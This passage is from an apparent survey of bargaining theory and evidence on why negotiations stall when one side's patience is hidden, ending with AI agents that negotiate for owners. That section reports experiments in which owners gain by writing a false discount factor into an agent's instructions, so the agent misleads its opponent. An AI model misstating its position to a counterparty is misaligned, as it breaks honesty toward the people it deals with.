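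Delay can also occur without stubbornness if the parties are optimistic. Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* considers bargainers who each expect to make more of the offers than the other side thinks they will, and who learn as the talks proceed. Each waits for experience to persuade the other. They reach agreement on a date that an observer could work out beforehand. If they learn slowly enough, they agree at once, because the other side would take too long to persuade. But at any given speed of learning, the delay can be arbitrarily long if the parties are patient enough. More patient parties wait longer here too, although they are not waiting to prove their patience.

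### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long a standoff can last, but it can also give the parties a reason to use up most of the available time. According to a Brown University profile, the economist Jack Fanning became interested in the question partly because of the summer of 2011, when the United States Congress argued for weeks over raising the debt ceiling and reached a deal just before the country would have defaulted.

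*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning 2016) explains why so many deals come at the last moment. In the model, nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive, and each side may be stubborn. Rational bargainers copy the demands of stubborn ones and risk missing the deadline in the hope that the other side will give in first.

The concession rates from the stubborn-type contest help to show why the deals bunch together. Suppose A demands a, B demands b, and the deadline has a chance h dt of arriving in the next short time dt, leaving both with nothing. By waiting, A now risks losing the 1 - b it could have had, as well as the interest on it. B must therefore concede at the rate

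λ_B = (r_A + h)(1 - b)/(a + b - 1)

to keep A willing to wait. If both demand 60% and A's rate is 10% a month, B concedes at a rate of 0.2 a month while the deadline is far off. Once the deadline is on average two weeks away, h is 2 a month and B concedes at a rate of 4.2, about twenty times as fast.

Patience also becomes much less useful. When stubborn types are very rare and hold to fixed demands, Fanning finds that the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution, whatever the parties' discount rates. In the running example that is an even split, so a patient B gets no more than an impatient one. This fits the earlier finding that a risk of collapse brings the shares closer together. The deadline threatens both sides equally, and the threat soon outweighs the interest they lose by waiting. If stubborn types can follow more complicated plans, however, the division approaches the solution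 of an ordinary alternating-offers game with the same deadline.

In Fanning's model nobody knows the date for certain. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) studies bargaining when only one side, the proposer, knows that the deadline has arrived. The proposer keeps offering the terms it likes best. The responder, who has lost track of time, sometimes refuses in case better terms are on the way. In the final period, the proposer may offer those better terms to save the deal, and the responder learns from that offer that time has run out. The responder's confusion gives him bargaining power, because the proposer cannot convince him earlier that this is his last chance. As in Fanning's model, the hidden fact is not patience.

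### News about a bargainer

Li adds an outside source of information about B's hidden patience to Rubinstein's 1985 model. Whenever it is A's turn to make an offer, A can instead leave the table for a round and receive a signal that both sides see about B's type, such as a newspaper report on B's finances. Each signal is right more often than not, and A can repeat this as many times as it likes.

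Li finds that A collects signals only before its first offer. After that offer, the two types of B either respond alike, which leaves A in the same position as before, or reveal themselves, which leaves A nothing more to learn. A also collects no signals if it is already quite sure which type it faces. Otherwise, if the source is accurate enough, A may wait for signals until it is sure enough.

With monthly offers and even odds that B is patient, A expects 41.2% of the surplus if it starts bargaining at once. Suppose A can instead wait a month for a signal that is right 90% of the time. If the signal points to an impatient B, A's belief that B is patient falls to 10%, and A expects 64.9%. If it points to a patient B, the belief rises to 90%, and A concedes and keeps 35.0%. The average is 50.0%, which is worth 45.2% today, so A waits. If the signal were right only 70% of the time, waiting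 would be worth 40.2%, and A would start bargaining at once.

| A's belief that B is patient | A bargains now | A waits a month for a 90% accurate signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.9% | about 58% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| 90% | 35.0% | about 33% |

A chooses this delay, so it does not show that B is patient. An observer who saw a month pass without an offer could conclude only that A was unsure. The delay could be shorter than a month. If the signals came daily, A would lose very little by waiting for several. When the timing of news does not depend on the parties, as with quarterly accounts, the delay persists however quickly they can exchange offers.

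A standoff thus lasts longer when information is still on its way, and it can end once the information has arrived. Political bargaining shows both effects. *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak 2022) describes a model by Basak and Joyee Deb in which two leaders negotiate over a policy without knowing which of them the public supports. The public's view will come out later, so the leaders wait to see which way opinion moves and then agree accordingly. Neither has private information, so neither is waiting to signal anything.

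In Basak's model, public opinion already favors one of the two leaders, and voters will punish a leader who compromises too far against it. If everyone knew which leader it favored, the other would concede immediately. But each leader has a small chance of being uninformed, which tempts the opponent to exaggerate how angry voters would be. This leads to a two-phase war of attrition, much like the one with a patient and an impatient B. Leaders who know the public is against them stop bluffing first, and uninformed leaders hold out longer.

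If the voters' tolerance and the leaders' discount rates stay fixed while the chance that a leader is uninformed shrinks to zero, the leaders agree almost at once. But for any given chance of being uninformed, however small, Basak finds cases with a lasting delay, especially where one leader's supporters tolerate very little compromise. The leaders know each other's discount rates throughout, but not what the other knows about the public.

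### Courts and auditors

A court can impose a result as well as provide information. In *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024), each side's claim is either justified or unjustified, and only that side knows which. A party with a justified claim never accepts less than it demands, so it behaves like a stubborn type. It also challenges its opponent whenever it gets the opportunity, for example by threatening to go to court. A party with an unjustified claim can bluff by issuing the same challenge. The opponent must then either give in or let the court decide, and the court can tell whose claim is justified.

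The right to challenge can hurt the party that has it. A party with a good case would have challenged by now, so each week without a challenge makes the opponent doubt its claim more. An unjustified party can still benefit from this right if it bluffs often enough to look stronger, but only when the opponent starts out neither too doubtful nor too sure of the party's claim.

When justified claims are very rare and only one side can challenge, the parties agree immediately. If there are also many possible demands to choose from, the division depends on discount rates as usual, except that the rate at which opportunities to challenge arrive replaces the challenger's discount rate if it is higher. Suppose A discounts at 10% a month and could challenge B about once every three and a third months, a rate of 30% a month. Against a B known to discount at 20% a month, A's share falls from 67% to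 40% because A bargains as if it were three times as impatient.

A court therefore shortens the standoff in this case, mostly without hearing the dispute. Ekmekci and Zhang note that 97% of civil lawsuits end before trial, and that 95% of salary arbitration cases in the National Hockey League settle before the hearing. But if both sides can challenge frequently, some surplus is lost even when justified claims are very rare.

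In their model, the hidden fact is whether a claim is justified, and the parties know each other's discount rates. An auditor who could check how patient B is would be a different case, but the running example gives some idea of what such an audit could be worth. If a patient B could prove its rate on the first day by opening its books to an auditor A trusted, it would not need the 3.5-month silence. It would therefore agree to an audit that cost up to about a tenth of the surplus, and A would gain from the audit too. If audits were cheap, A could also treat a refusal as a sign of impatience, and neither type would need to wait.

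### Escalation under better information

In Li's model, A learns about its opponent, while Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study what happens when the parties learn more about themselves. Two parties escalate a conflict step by step, and each decides how far to go before it concedes. If disaster strikes first, at a point that neither can predict, both get nothing. Otherwise, the party that concedes gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus its benefit from winning. Each party has only a private estimate of its own benefit. The parties make no offers.

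When both sides have better estimates of their own benefit from winning, a concession before disaster is more likely, provided the two benefits are independent and the average estimate stays the same. Suppose winning is worth 1 on average. If the parties know only that average, one of them concedes in time in about 67% of conflicts in equilibrium. If each learns its own benefit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the figure rises to 79%. Parties that learn they have a lot to gain hold out longer, and those that learn they have little to gain give in sooner. The earlier concessions have the larger effect because a single concession ends the conflict.

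Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If winning is worth 2 to both parties and they know it, only half of conflicts end with one of them conceding in time.

If the two sides start out alike, telling only one of them a little more about its own stakes also helps, to a first approximation half as much as improving both sides' information. If they are already unequal, a small improvement on one side can make disaster more likely, so a mediator who helped only one side think through its interests could prolong the conflict.

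Sorokin and Winter point out that the accumulating risk of disaster works like a discount factor. Both parties face the same risk, so neither is hiding how fast its payoff shrinks. As in Cramton's models, each party hides how much it stands to gain. Sorokin and Winter's result supports better private knowledge of one's own stakes, but it does not show that better knowledge of one's own discount rate would shorten a standoff.

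### One reputation, several opponents

Information about a bargainer may also come from its other disputes. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central party, such as a firm, that bargains with two others, such as a large union and a small one. Each of the three may be stubborn, and a firm that is stubborn with one union is stubborn with both. Everyone sees every concession, so if the firm gives in to one union, the other immediately learns that the firm is not stubborn. In equilibrium, a firm that gives in after the start gives in to both unions at the same time.

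The link makes no difference if the firm begins with at least as strong a reputation for stubbornness as either union, but it matters if one union has the strongest reputation. Suppose the chance of being stubborn is 8% for the large union, 4% for the firm and 2% for the small union. If the disputes were separate, the small union would give in to the firm at the outset half the time, and the firm would give in to the large union at the outset half the time.

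When the disputes are linked, the large union can wait at first while the firm and the small union contest theirs. Conceding at this stage hurts the firm more, because it gives up the chance of winning both disputes instead of one. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser show that the small union must concede faster during this early phase than it would alone, to keep the firm willing to hold out. Meanwhile, the dispute with the large union makes no progress. The small union is also less likely to concede at the start, and the firm may have to concede then instead.

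In this example the firm and the large union both do worse than they would in separate disputes, and the small union does better. The firm's loss grows with the amount at stake in its dispute with the large union, and does not disappear as stubborn types become rare, as long as the three reputations keep the same proportions.

All three parties share one known discount rate, so these results are about hidden stubbornness. Something similar might happen with hidden patience, since a firm short of cash is short of it in every negotiation. If the firm settled quickly with one union, the other would then have reason to think it could not wait long, and a patient firm might hold out in a small dispute mainly to convince its opponent in a larger one that it can wait.

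## Do people wait to show patience? Laboratory and field evidence

Bargainers have a reason to look patient only if people give better terms to patient opponents. Experimenters can test whether people do this by telling both sides what each will lose by waiting.

### When both sides know the cost of waiting

Most experimenters create impatience by reducing the money at stake after every refusal. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) reduced it each time by 10% for one player and 20% for the other, giving them discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. The game was close to Rubinstein's, except that a coin toss decided who would propose next.

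*A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes a bargaining experiment in which player 1 gained two units for each unit player 2 gave up. Rubinstein's theory predicts a deal of 4 each if player 2 is the patient one, and 8 for player 1 and 2 for player 2 if player 1 is. Each subject first played eight games against a computer meant to accustom them to one of these deals, and then 16 games against other people.

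Subjects who had practised on the unequal deal moved steadily towards 4 each when player 2 was patient, but stayed at about 7 and 2.5 when player 1 was. Both groups had practised on the same deal, so the gap between them shows that subjects responded to patience. But subjects who had practised on 4 each hardly moved when player 1 was patient, although the theory predicts 8 and 2. Patience therefore had little effect unless it favoured an equal split. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson conclude that learning, rationality and fairness all matter. To match the size of the changes, they had to assume that people lean towards refusing unequal offers.

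In an experiment of this kind, subjects collect their money at the end of the session however long they bargain, so they calculate a loss without having to wait for their money. In a 2001 experiment described by Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) in *Patience Is Power*, Manzini made subjects wait. She first measured each subject's discount factor. The subjects then bargained for up to two rounds, and she paid them the next day if they agreed in the first round and a month later if they agreed in the second. Those who made the opening offer knew their opponent's discount factor, but their offers were practically unrelated to it. Manzini concluded that bargaining distracts people from time altogether.

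Kim and his co-authors reached a different conclusion when they assigned the cost of waiting themselves. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over $50, taking turns to make offers. The students finished bargaining within one session, but each refusal postponed their eventual payment by a week for some and by a month for others. A student who loses a week per refusal is in effect more patient than one who loses a month, and both members of each pair knew both delays. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance that the game would end with nothing for either side. Each student played ten games against changing opponents and was paid for one.

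| Pairing | Average opening demand, more patient side | Average opening demand, less patient side | Equal splits refused, more patient side | Equal splits refused, less patient side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week against a month per refusal | 54.1% | 52.1% | 7% | 4% |
| The same, with an extra week's wait for both | 53.2% | 53.2% | 8% | 2% |
| A week each, with an extra week's wait for one | 53.3% | 51.9% | 8% | 2% |

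In the first pairing, students who lost only a week per refusal demanded more than those who lost a month. The difference was highly statistically significant and grew to about three percentage points in the last five games. The second pairing removed immediate cash for both sides, and the difference in average demands disappeared, although the weekly students still refused equal splits significantly more often than the monthly ones. The third pairing tested for present bias. Both students lost a week per refusal, but one could not be paid that day even if they agreed immediately. This would not matter to someone who discounts at a constant rate, but someone with present bias would find it easier to refuse without the prospect of immediate cash, and the students in that position did demand more.

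These effects are small. About half of all opening offers were equal splits, and no group's average demand exceeded 55%. This is partly because the bargaining could end suddenly, which gave both sides the same strong reason to settle. If the students discounted money at 1% a week, Rubinstein's formula without that risk would give the weekly student 80% of the $50 as first proposer, and the monthly student 20%. With the risk, the figures are 60% and 55%. On that assumption, the observed gap of two or three points is about half of the five points the theory implies.

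Heggedal and McKay, in *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* (2024), replaced the random ending with fixed deadlines of two or three rounds. Kim and colleagues report that this reproduced their own findings about time preferences, again with small effects. Earlier attempts to change bargaining outcomes by changing discount factors had mostly failed.

People can therefore recognize a patience advantage and use it, but they stay close to an equal split. In the running example, B would wait 3.5 months to gain an extra third of the surplus. If looking patient gained B only two or three percentage points, it would have little reason to wait. Suppose an impatient B could get 52% at once, or 54% after a wait that made it look patient. At a discount rate of 20% a month, a wait of less than six days would be enough to deter it from copying a patient B.

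### When one side's position is hidden

No published experiment appears to have given bargainers a discount rate that their opponents did not know, as in Rubinstein's 1985 model. Experiments with AI agents have not done so either, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) told both sides both discount factors and left hidden patience to future work.

The students in *Patience Is Power* did have private information, because nobody knew how an opponent felt about waiting for money. The researchers measured these attitudes for some of the students after the bargaining. Patient students tended to ask for more, but almost none of the relationships were statistically significant. Students' knowledge of the assigned delays mattered more than their private patience.

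Participants refused about a quarter of opening offers in every treatment. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden information played some part, since every opening offer should have been accepted if hidden attitudes had no influence. But each refusal carried a one-in-four chance of losing everything, a probability they chose partly to make signalling risky. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long people would hold out if the risk were lower.

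The closest laboratory experiments hide the value of the deal rather than the cost of waiting. The Coase conjecture implies that a seller will open at a lower price when waiting a round costs less, but experiments have mostly found the opposite. In 2000, Stanley Reynolds, who had studied such games in the laboratory, doubted that any design would produce results in line with the conjecture.

A seller who doesn't know a buyer's value may also be unsure why the buyer refused a price. The buyer may have a low value, or may think the price unfair and refuse it at any value. If the seller suspects that some buyers refuse on principle, she cannot interpret a refusal as the theory assumes. She would face the same ambiguity if patience were hidden, which makes hidden-value experiments a poor guide to the effects of hidden patience.

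In an experiment on stubbornness published in 2015, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer had subjects play a version of Abreu and Gul's model. According to Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's summary, subjects responded to the possibility of a stubborn opponent, but they made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts. One reading is that subjects behaved as if stubborn opponents were more common than they were.

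Abreu and colleagues derive near-immediate agreement when stubborn opponents are very rare, but that result may not apply if people expect a fair number of them. The subjects in this experiment, however, were guessing about stubbornness, not patience.

### Haggling on eBay

In field data, by contrast, the stakes are real and the parties can time their replies, but researchers don't know the parties' discount rates.

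The richest source is a public record of tens of millions of negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers can exchange offers instead of trading at the listed price. Backus and co-authors released it in 2020. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite their finding that only about a third of these negotiations end in immediate agreement and that many end with no deal, some after a considerable delay. Rubinstein's model, in which the parties know everything about each other, predicts immediate agreement instead. But some negotiations may have failed because the buyer valued the item less than the seller did, which left no gain to share.

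Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used this record to study what happens when one side takes longer to reply. Offers stand for 48 hours, and on average buyers take 6.1 hours to make a counter-offer and sellers take 5.4. Simply comparing slow and fast replies would mislead, because people may reply slowly when they don't much want the item. Fong and Waisman therefore predicted each person's delay from the same person's delay in an earlier negotiation, with a different opponent and over a different item. The idea is that someone who has been offline a lot lately will reply late to everybody, and the opponent will see the late reply but not the reason for it.

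| Effect of doubling the delay | Seller replies later | Buyer replies later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other side accepts | down 0.4 points | up 1.3 points |
| Chance that the other side makes a counter-offer | down 1.7 points | down 2.1 points |
| Chance that the other side declines | up 1.9 points | up 0.9 points |
| Chance of a sale | down 1.3 points | no clear effect |
| Final price, relative to the buyer's first offer | up $0.74 | no clear effect |

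Fong and Waisman find that when one side is slow to respond in eBay bargaining, the other stops haggling sooner. A seller who waits for a slow buyer becomes more likely to accept the buyer's terms, while a buyer who waits for a slow seller becomes more likely to give up. The effects hold even for delays shorter than the average and for goods listed below $30. The researchers suggest that buyers may hold the stronger position, or may lose interest while the seller is silent.

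Waiting got sellers slightly better terms but made a sale less likely. Doubling the delay raises the seller's gain by an average of 74 cents on each item sold and lowers the chance of a sale, which is about 30%, by 1.3 percentage points. The longer wait is therefore worthwhile only if the seller would gain less than about $16 from selling the item instead of keeping it. Sellers with more to gain do better to answer promptly. Slow buyers had their offers accepted more often but did not get a better price overall.

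These replies are consistent with delay as a sign of strength, but hardly with delay as a sign of patience. Consider a buyer who hopes to gain $30 from a purchase and waits 6.1 hours. The wait costs him 5 cents if his discount rate is 20% a month, and about 1 cent if it is 5%. Waiting therefore costs an impatient buyer only about 4 cents more than a patient one, which is too little to stop him from copying the patient buyer, so the wait could not separate them.

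Delaying on eBay hurts a buyer because someone else may buy the item or the seller may drop out. The expected loss is larger for a buyer with more to gain, but almost the same for a patient and an impatient buyer with the same gain. A wait of a few hours can therefore separate buyers by how much they want the item, but hardly at all by how patient they are.

Fong and Waisman reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They use a person's offers, relative to the price of similar goods, as a rough measure of how much the person values the item. By this measure, slower sellers value their items more and slower buyers value them less, as Cramton's 1992 model predicts. But a patient seller would also ask for a higher price, so the measure cannot distinguish a high value from a low discount rate. Fong and Waisman say they cannot tell which of the two a delay reveals, or whether people delay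 on purpose at all.

A person's delays are correlated across negotiations, which the value of a particular item cannot explain. The correlation may come from how often the person looks at eBay, as Fong and Waisman assume, or from the person's patience. If it comes from patience, slow sellers will also be tougher in other ways, and some of the effect credited to delay will come from toughness. The content of messages between buyers and sellers might help separate the two, but the data do not include it.

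### Ransoms and strikes

Fong and Waisman know of only one earlier attempt to measure the causal effect of delay in real negotiations. Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy studied thousands of captives whom Barbary pirates held in Algiers and released for ransom between 1575 and 1692. They found that longer delays led to lower ransoms, in a setting where the waits were long enough to be costly.

To isolate the effect of delay, the ransom study used the distances between the captives' hometowns, the cities where the negotiating teams were based and the ports from which the teams sailed. This helps show whether delay lowered the price, but makes it harder to tell why. If the captors knew that a rescue was slow because the family lived far away, they could not infer from the delay how long the family was prepared to wait. The price may have fallen because the captors could not tell a distant family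 from a reluctant one, or because a captive was expensive to keep. The record also covers only captives whose ransoms were paid, so it leaves out the families who held out and failed.

Strikes tend to last longer when there is more uncertainty about what the employer can pay, as models with hidden information predict. But many strikes end in a compromise, which cannot happen in a simple war of attrition. Since the uncertainty is usually about the firm's profits, strikes are closer to a case of hidden value than of hidden patience.

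### Other reasons to wait

A long delay might mean that a bargainer is patient, has little to gain, or was away from the computer. But a short pause can also suggest that a buyer was tempted, so sellers in street markets sometimes bargain harder with one who hesitates before turning down a price. Bargainers may also delay for several other reasons that involve neither hidden patience nor hidden value.

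One possible explanation for delay is concern for fairness. In Kohler's *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining* (2012), a seller and a buyer have three rounds to divide a sum, with the seller making the first and third offers and the buyer making the second. The buyer either cares only about money or is envious and will not accept less than half, and the seller does not know which.

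Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 40%, and the seller thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer cares only about money. In Kohler's equilibrium she asks for 76%, and a buyer who cares only about money accepts the remaining 24%. An envious buyer refuses and offers her nothing in the second round. She turns that down and offers him half in the third. Half after two rounds of delay is worth 18% today, so the buyer who cares only about money does better by accepting 24% at once than by copying the envious buyer. Delay separates these two buyers as it separates a patient B from an impatient one, although waiting reduces the value of both buyers' payoffs at the same rate.

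A bargainer's response to an equal split can help distinguish these cases. The envious buyer accepts half as soon as he can get it, while a B holding out for two-thirds refuses. In the experiment with weekly and monthly delays, the more patient side refused equal splits 7% or 8% of the time, and the less patient side 2% to 4%. Envy does not explain the extra refusals. But more than nine in ten patient students accepted an equal split, so most people who refuse an offer in such games are probably objecting to being offered less than half.

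Unusual time preferences could also cause delay, but Schweighofer‐Kodritsch's theorem rules out ordinary present bias as the cause. The students in *Patience Is Power* behaved as if their opponents had present bias, and some comparisons suggested that impatience fades gradually for more distant dates, which also implies present bias. So the time preferences found in the laboratory should speed up a deal.

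The theorem assumes, however, that people foresee how impatient they will be later. Someone who wrongly expects to be patient next month might start a standoff and then abandon it. To test whether time preferences of any kind cause delay by themselves, an experimenter could fully reveal each side's preferences to the other. Delay caused by hidden patience should then disappear, leaving any delay caused by the preferences themselves.

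A bargainer may also lose track of how much time is left. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, a revised version of *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, extends this idea beyond forgetfulness. A committee may know the date but still negotiate under a mandate with a list of acceptable proposals that does not change as the deadline approaches. It can then refuse a last-minute ultimatum because its mandate does not allow it to accept, and an opponent who knows this may give way.

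In the equilibrium with delay in Wittbrodt's model, when both sides are patient enough, the chance of immediate agreement depends only on how much worse the responder's preferred deal is for the proposer. If the proposer would get 60 from her own terms and 40 from his, he accepts her terms at once with probability 40/60, or two-thirds. Making either side more patient does not change that figure, but a more patient responder makes the deal more likely to fail. If hidden patience were the cause, the length of the delay would depend on how much each side loses by waiting. A visible countdown might also help tell the two explanations apart, because it would remove a forgetful responder's confusion but leave the responder's patience hidden. It would not help if the responder were a committee whose mandate ignores the clock. Finding no delay would not count against Wittbrodt's model, because it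 also has equilibria in which the parties agree at once.

The method that Kim and colleagues developed could test hidden patience directly. An experimenter could again postpone B's payment by a week or a month for each refusal, but tell A only the probability of each delay. The sum to be divided would be known, so a refusal could not mean that B valued the deal less. The experimenter would have to drop the random ending and let B decide how long to stay silent, so that B could signal patience. If B waits to show patience, Bs with weekly delays should hold out longer than those with monthly delays, and A should offer more to a B that has held out. In a second group, A would know B's delay from the start. Envy, present bias and confusion about the rules would be just as common in that group and would account for any waiting there, so the difference in waiting between the two groups would measure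 how much people wait to show their patience.

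## When the other bargainer is an AI agent with unknown waiting costs

Companies have begun to let software bargain for them. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. These agents run on large language models, programs that learn from text and can write their own messages and offers. When an agent turns down an offer and time passes, the supplier is in A's position and has to guess whether the other side can easily wait. From here on, A is a person and B is an AI agent that bargains for an owner.

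### Whose patience is hidden

When B was a person or a firm, one discount rate described both what B lost by waiting and how B behaved. With an agent, the two can differ. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes the owner's real cost of delay (economic patience) from the discount factor that the owner writes into the agent's instructions (strategic patience). Agents can exchange offers within seconds, but the owner's costs build up over weeks and depend on how long its staff take to review and approve a deal. An instruction to discount by 10% a round therefore has little to do with real time. An owner who discounts at 20% a month would take 16 days to lose that much.

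The model may also have a habit of holding out or giving in that nobody wrote into its instructions. One way to look for such a habit is to have the model choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces one model's explanation of its answers to such questions. According to that explanation, the model had no preferences, no sense of time and no use for money, and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the model's answers describe human impatience rather than its own.

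*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also relies on choices between sooner and later rewards, and adds that researchers must check whether a model's discounting stays stable across contexts. In game theory, a bargainer's type has to stay the same from one day to the next. If a model's patience changes with the wording of a message, A can learn little about that patience from a refusal.

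Other evidence suggests that an agent may hold out without weighing the cost of delay. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyer and seller could agree on any price from $225,000 to $235,000. When the two sides exchanged only numbers, every model playing the buyer opened at $225,000, while human buyers opened nearer the middle of that range. The models still held to fixed points when the paper varied which side had more bargaining power.

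Agents may also fail to notice time passing. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had models negotiate under a time limit. They did badly when they were told the limit only once. They closed more deals when every turn included a short reminder that the deadline was near, and this vague reminder worked better than an exact countdown. An agent that stalls for a week may therefore be unaware of the date rather than patient.

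What A can learn from a delay depends on who loses by waiting. Suppose an impatient owner, with a rate of 20% a month, instructs its agent to behave like the patient B of the running example. The agent refuses 1/3 of the surplus, stays silent for 3.5 months and gets 2/3. To the owner, 2/3 after 3.5 months is worth the same as the 1/3 it could have had on the first day, so it gains nothing by writing false instructions. A long wait in calendar time can therefore reveal the owner's real waiting cost, even though the instructions alone reveal nothing. The number of refusals is much weaker evidence, because a hundred refusals at five seconds each would cost the impatient owner less than 0.01% of its share.

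### Patience settings that both sides know

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows how much the written setting matters. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. For up to ten rounds, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. The instructions told each agent both sides' discount factors, which were 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 per round.

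In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the buyer's share of the surplus four factors explained: the patience settings, the level of demand, who made the first offer, and how advanced the model was. Together the four explained only about 15% of the variation. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total. The calculation left out which company made the model, though buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

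The agents responded to patience in the direction theory predicts, but like the students who bargained over $50, they stayed closer to an equal split. When the seller was much more patient (0.9 against 0.4), buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers got 71%, compared with a predicted 91% or so.

Nearly 99% of the negotiations between the AI agents ended in agreement, but this took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. The most advanced models took more rounds than the weakest. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller against the smaller GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, and it kept 65% of the surplus, compared with GPT-5-mini's 48%. Both faced the same range of patience settings, so a buyer would have been wrong to take GPT-5.2's extra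 refusals as a sign that its owner was patient.

The researchers then tested whether an owner gains by misstating its patience. They varied the discount factor in one agent's instructions, kept its opponent's at 0.9, and valued the result at the owner's true discount factor. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if their instructions gave it as 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, the honest setting was best on average for every seller, but five of the nine models did better as buyers if their instructions made them less patient. The size of these gains is uncertain because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, a method that can never show a loss.

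An owner who overstates its patience benefits because its agent holds out longer and because the opponent, who has read the false figure as fact, expects the agent to hold out longer. In a real negotiation, the opponent would have reason to doubt the figure. The experiment therefore shows how much a bargainer gains from patience that both sides know about, but it doesn't test how agents or people infer patience.

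*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for negotiating agents, comes closer to testing bargaining with hidden patience. The agent under test faces a simulated opponent whose urgency varies while the terms it could accept stay the same, which separates time pressure from the size of the stake. The agent is not told how urgent the matter is and sees only the opponent's offers and messages, whose wording may hint that the opponent is ready to concede, holding firm or applying pressure. But the opponent is a program that drops hints according to a rule, and no human takes part.

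### What a person should offer

Suppose that A still discounts at 10% a month, and that the agent's possible rates are a tenth of those in the running example, or 2% a month if it is impatient and 0.5% if it is patient. Nobody has measured such rates for real agents, but they are plausible if the owner is a firm with ordinary access to credit, since 0.5% a month is about 6% a year. Assume also that the owner has written its true rate into the agent's instructions, so it no longer matters whether A is trying to infer the agent's patience or the owner's.

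With rapid offers and known rates, A would get 16.7% of the surplus from the impatient agent and 4.8% from the patient one. A can therefore open by offering the agent 83.3%, which only the impatient agent accepts, or 95.2%, which both accept. The separating formula from the earlier discussion of waiting, ln(b_2/b_1)/r_1, gives the silence that a patient agent needs after refusing 83.3%:

t* = ln(0.952/0.833)/0.02 = 6.7 months

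This delay is nearly twice the earlier 3.5 months, even though passing for patient would now raise an impatient agent's share by only a seventh, whereas before it would have doubled it. The delay is longer because the agent loses only 2% a month while it waits, so it takes a long time to lose even a small gain.

The person who waits those 6.7 months gets 4.8% at the end, worth 2.4% today. Offering 83.3% is better than offering 95.2% when

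(1 - β_2) × 0.167 + β_2 × 0.024 > 0.048

which holds when the probability that the agent is patient is below about 84%. On a deal worth $1,000 to the two sides together, A gets $48 by conceding at once. By opening low, A gets $167 or $24, which averages $96 at even odds. Offers in between never beat both of these, because A now discounts faster than even the impatient agent.

| Agent's possible rates, per month | Separating wait | A's share from an impatient agent | A's share from a patient agent, at once | The same after the wait, valued today | A opens low if the chance of a patient agent is below |
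|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 5% | 3.5 months | 66.7% | 33.3% | 23.6% | 77% |
| 2% or 0.5% | 6.7 months | 16.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 84% |
| 0.2% or 0.05% | 7.4 months | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 85% |

The wait does not keep growing as the agent becomes more patient. When both of the agent's rates are tiny compared with r_A, the logarithm of (r_A + r_1)/(r_A + r_2) is roughly (r_1 - r_2)/r_A, so the wait tends to

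(1 - r_2/r_1)/r_A

The limit is 0.75/0.10, or 7.5 months. It depends on the agent's rates only through their ratio, and it is inversely proportional to the human's discount rate, so a person who discounted at 5% a month would face a limit of 15 months.

The human, A, loses a much larger fraction of its share by waiting than the patient agent does. In the 6.7-month case, A loses 49% of its share and the agent loses 3%. In the limit, A loses 53% and the agent almost nothing. As a fraction of the whole surplus, though, the agent loses more in the 6.7-month case, 3.1% compared with A's 2.3%, because it has nearly all of the surplus to lose. Together they waste about 5% of the surplus, compared with about a fifth in the 3.5-month standoff. A very patient agent makes the standoff longer but less wasteful, mainly because it leaves the human so little to lose.

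This calculation assumes that A's offer doesn't change during the silence, as in the 3.5-month example. Under Rubinstein's fixed turns and rapid offers, A should instead concede once the chance that the agent is patient passes 60%. This cutoff is the same as before because it depends only on the ratio of the agent's two rates. If very rare stubborn bargainers decide the outcome, A gets 4.8% whatever the chance that the agent is patient. If A put that chance at 70%, it would open low when its offer can't change during the silence, but concede under the other two sets of rules.

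The calculation also assumes that the final shares are known, which matters more than the exact rates. People rarely accept a 5% share, and the agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* didn't push their advantage that far. If an agent known to be impatient would instead get 55% and one known to be patient 60%, the patient agent would need to stay silent for only 4.4 months. But A would lose far more from each month of delay, because A would be waiting for 40% of the surplus. A should then open low only if the chance of a patient agent is below about 26%.

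Nor are there likely to be only two types, since an owner can write any number into an agent's instructions. If the agent's rate could lie anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, each type would have to wait long enough to deter the slightly less patient type next to it. These waits add up to

ln(a_1/a_2)/r_A

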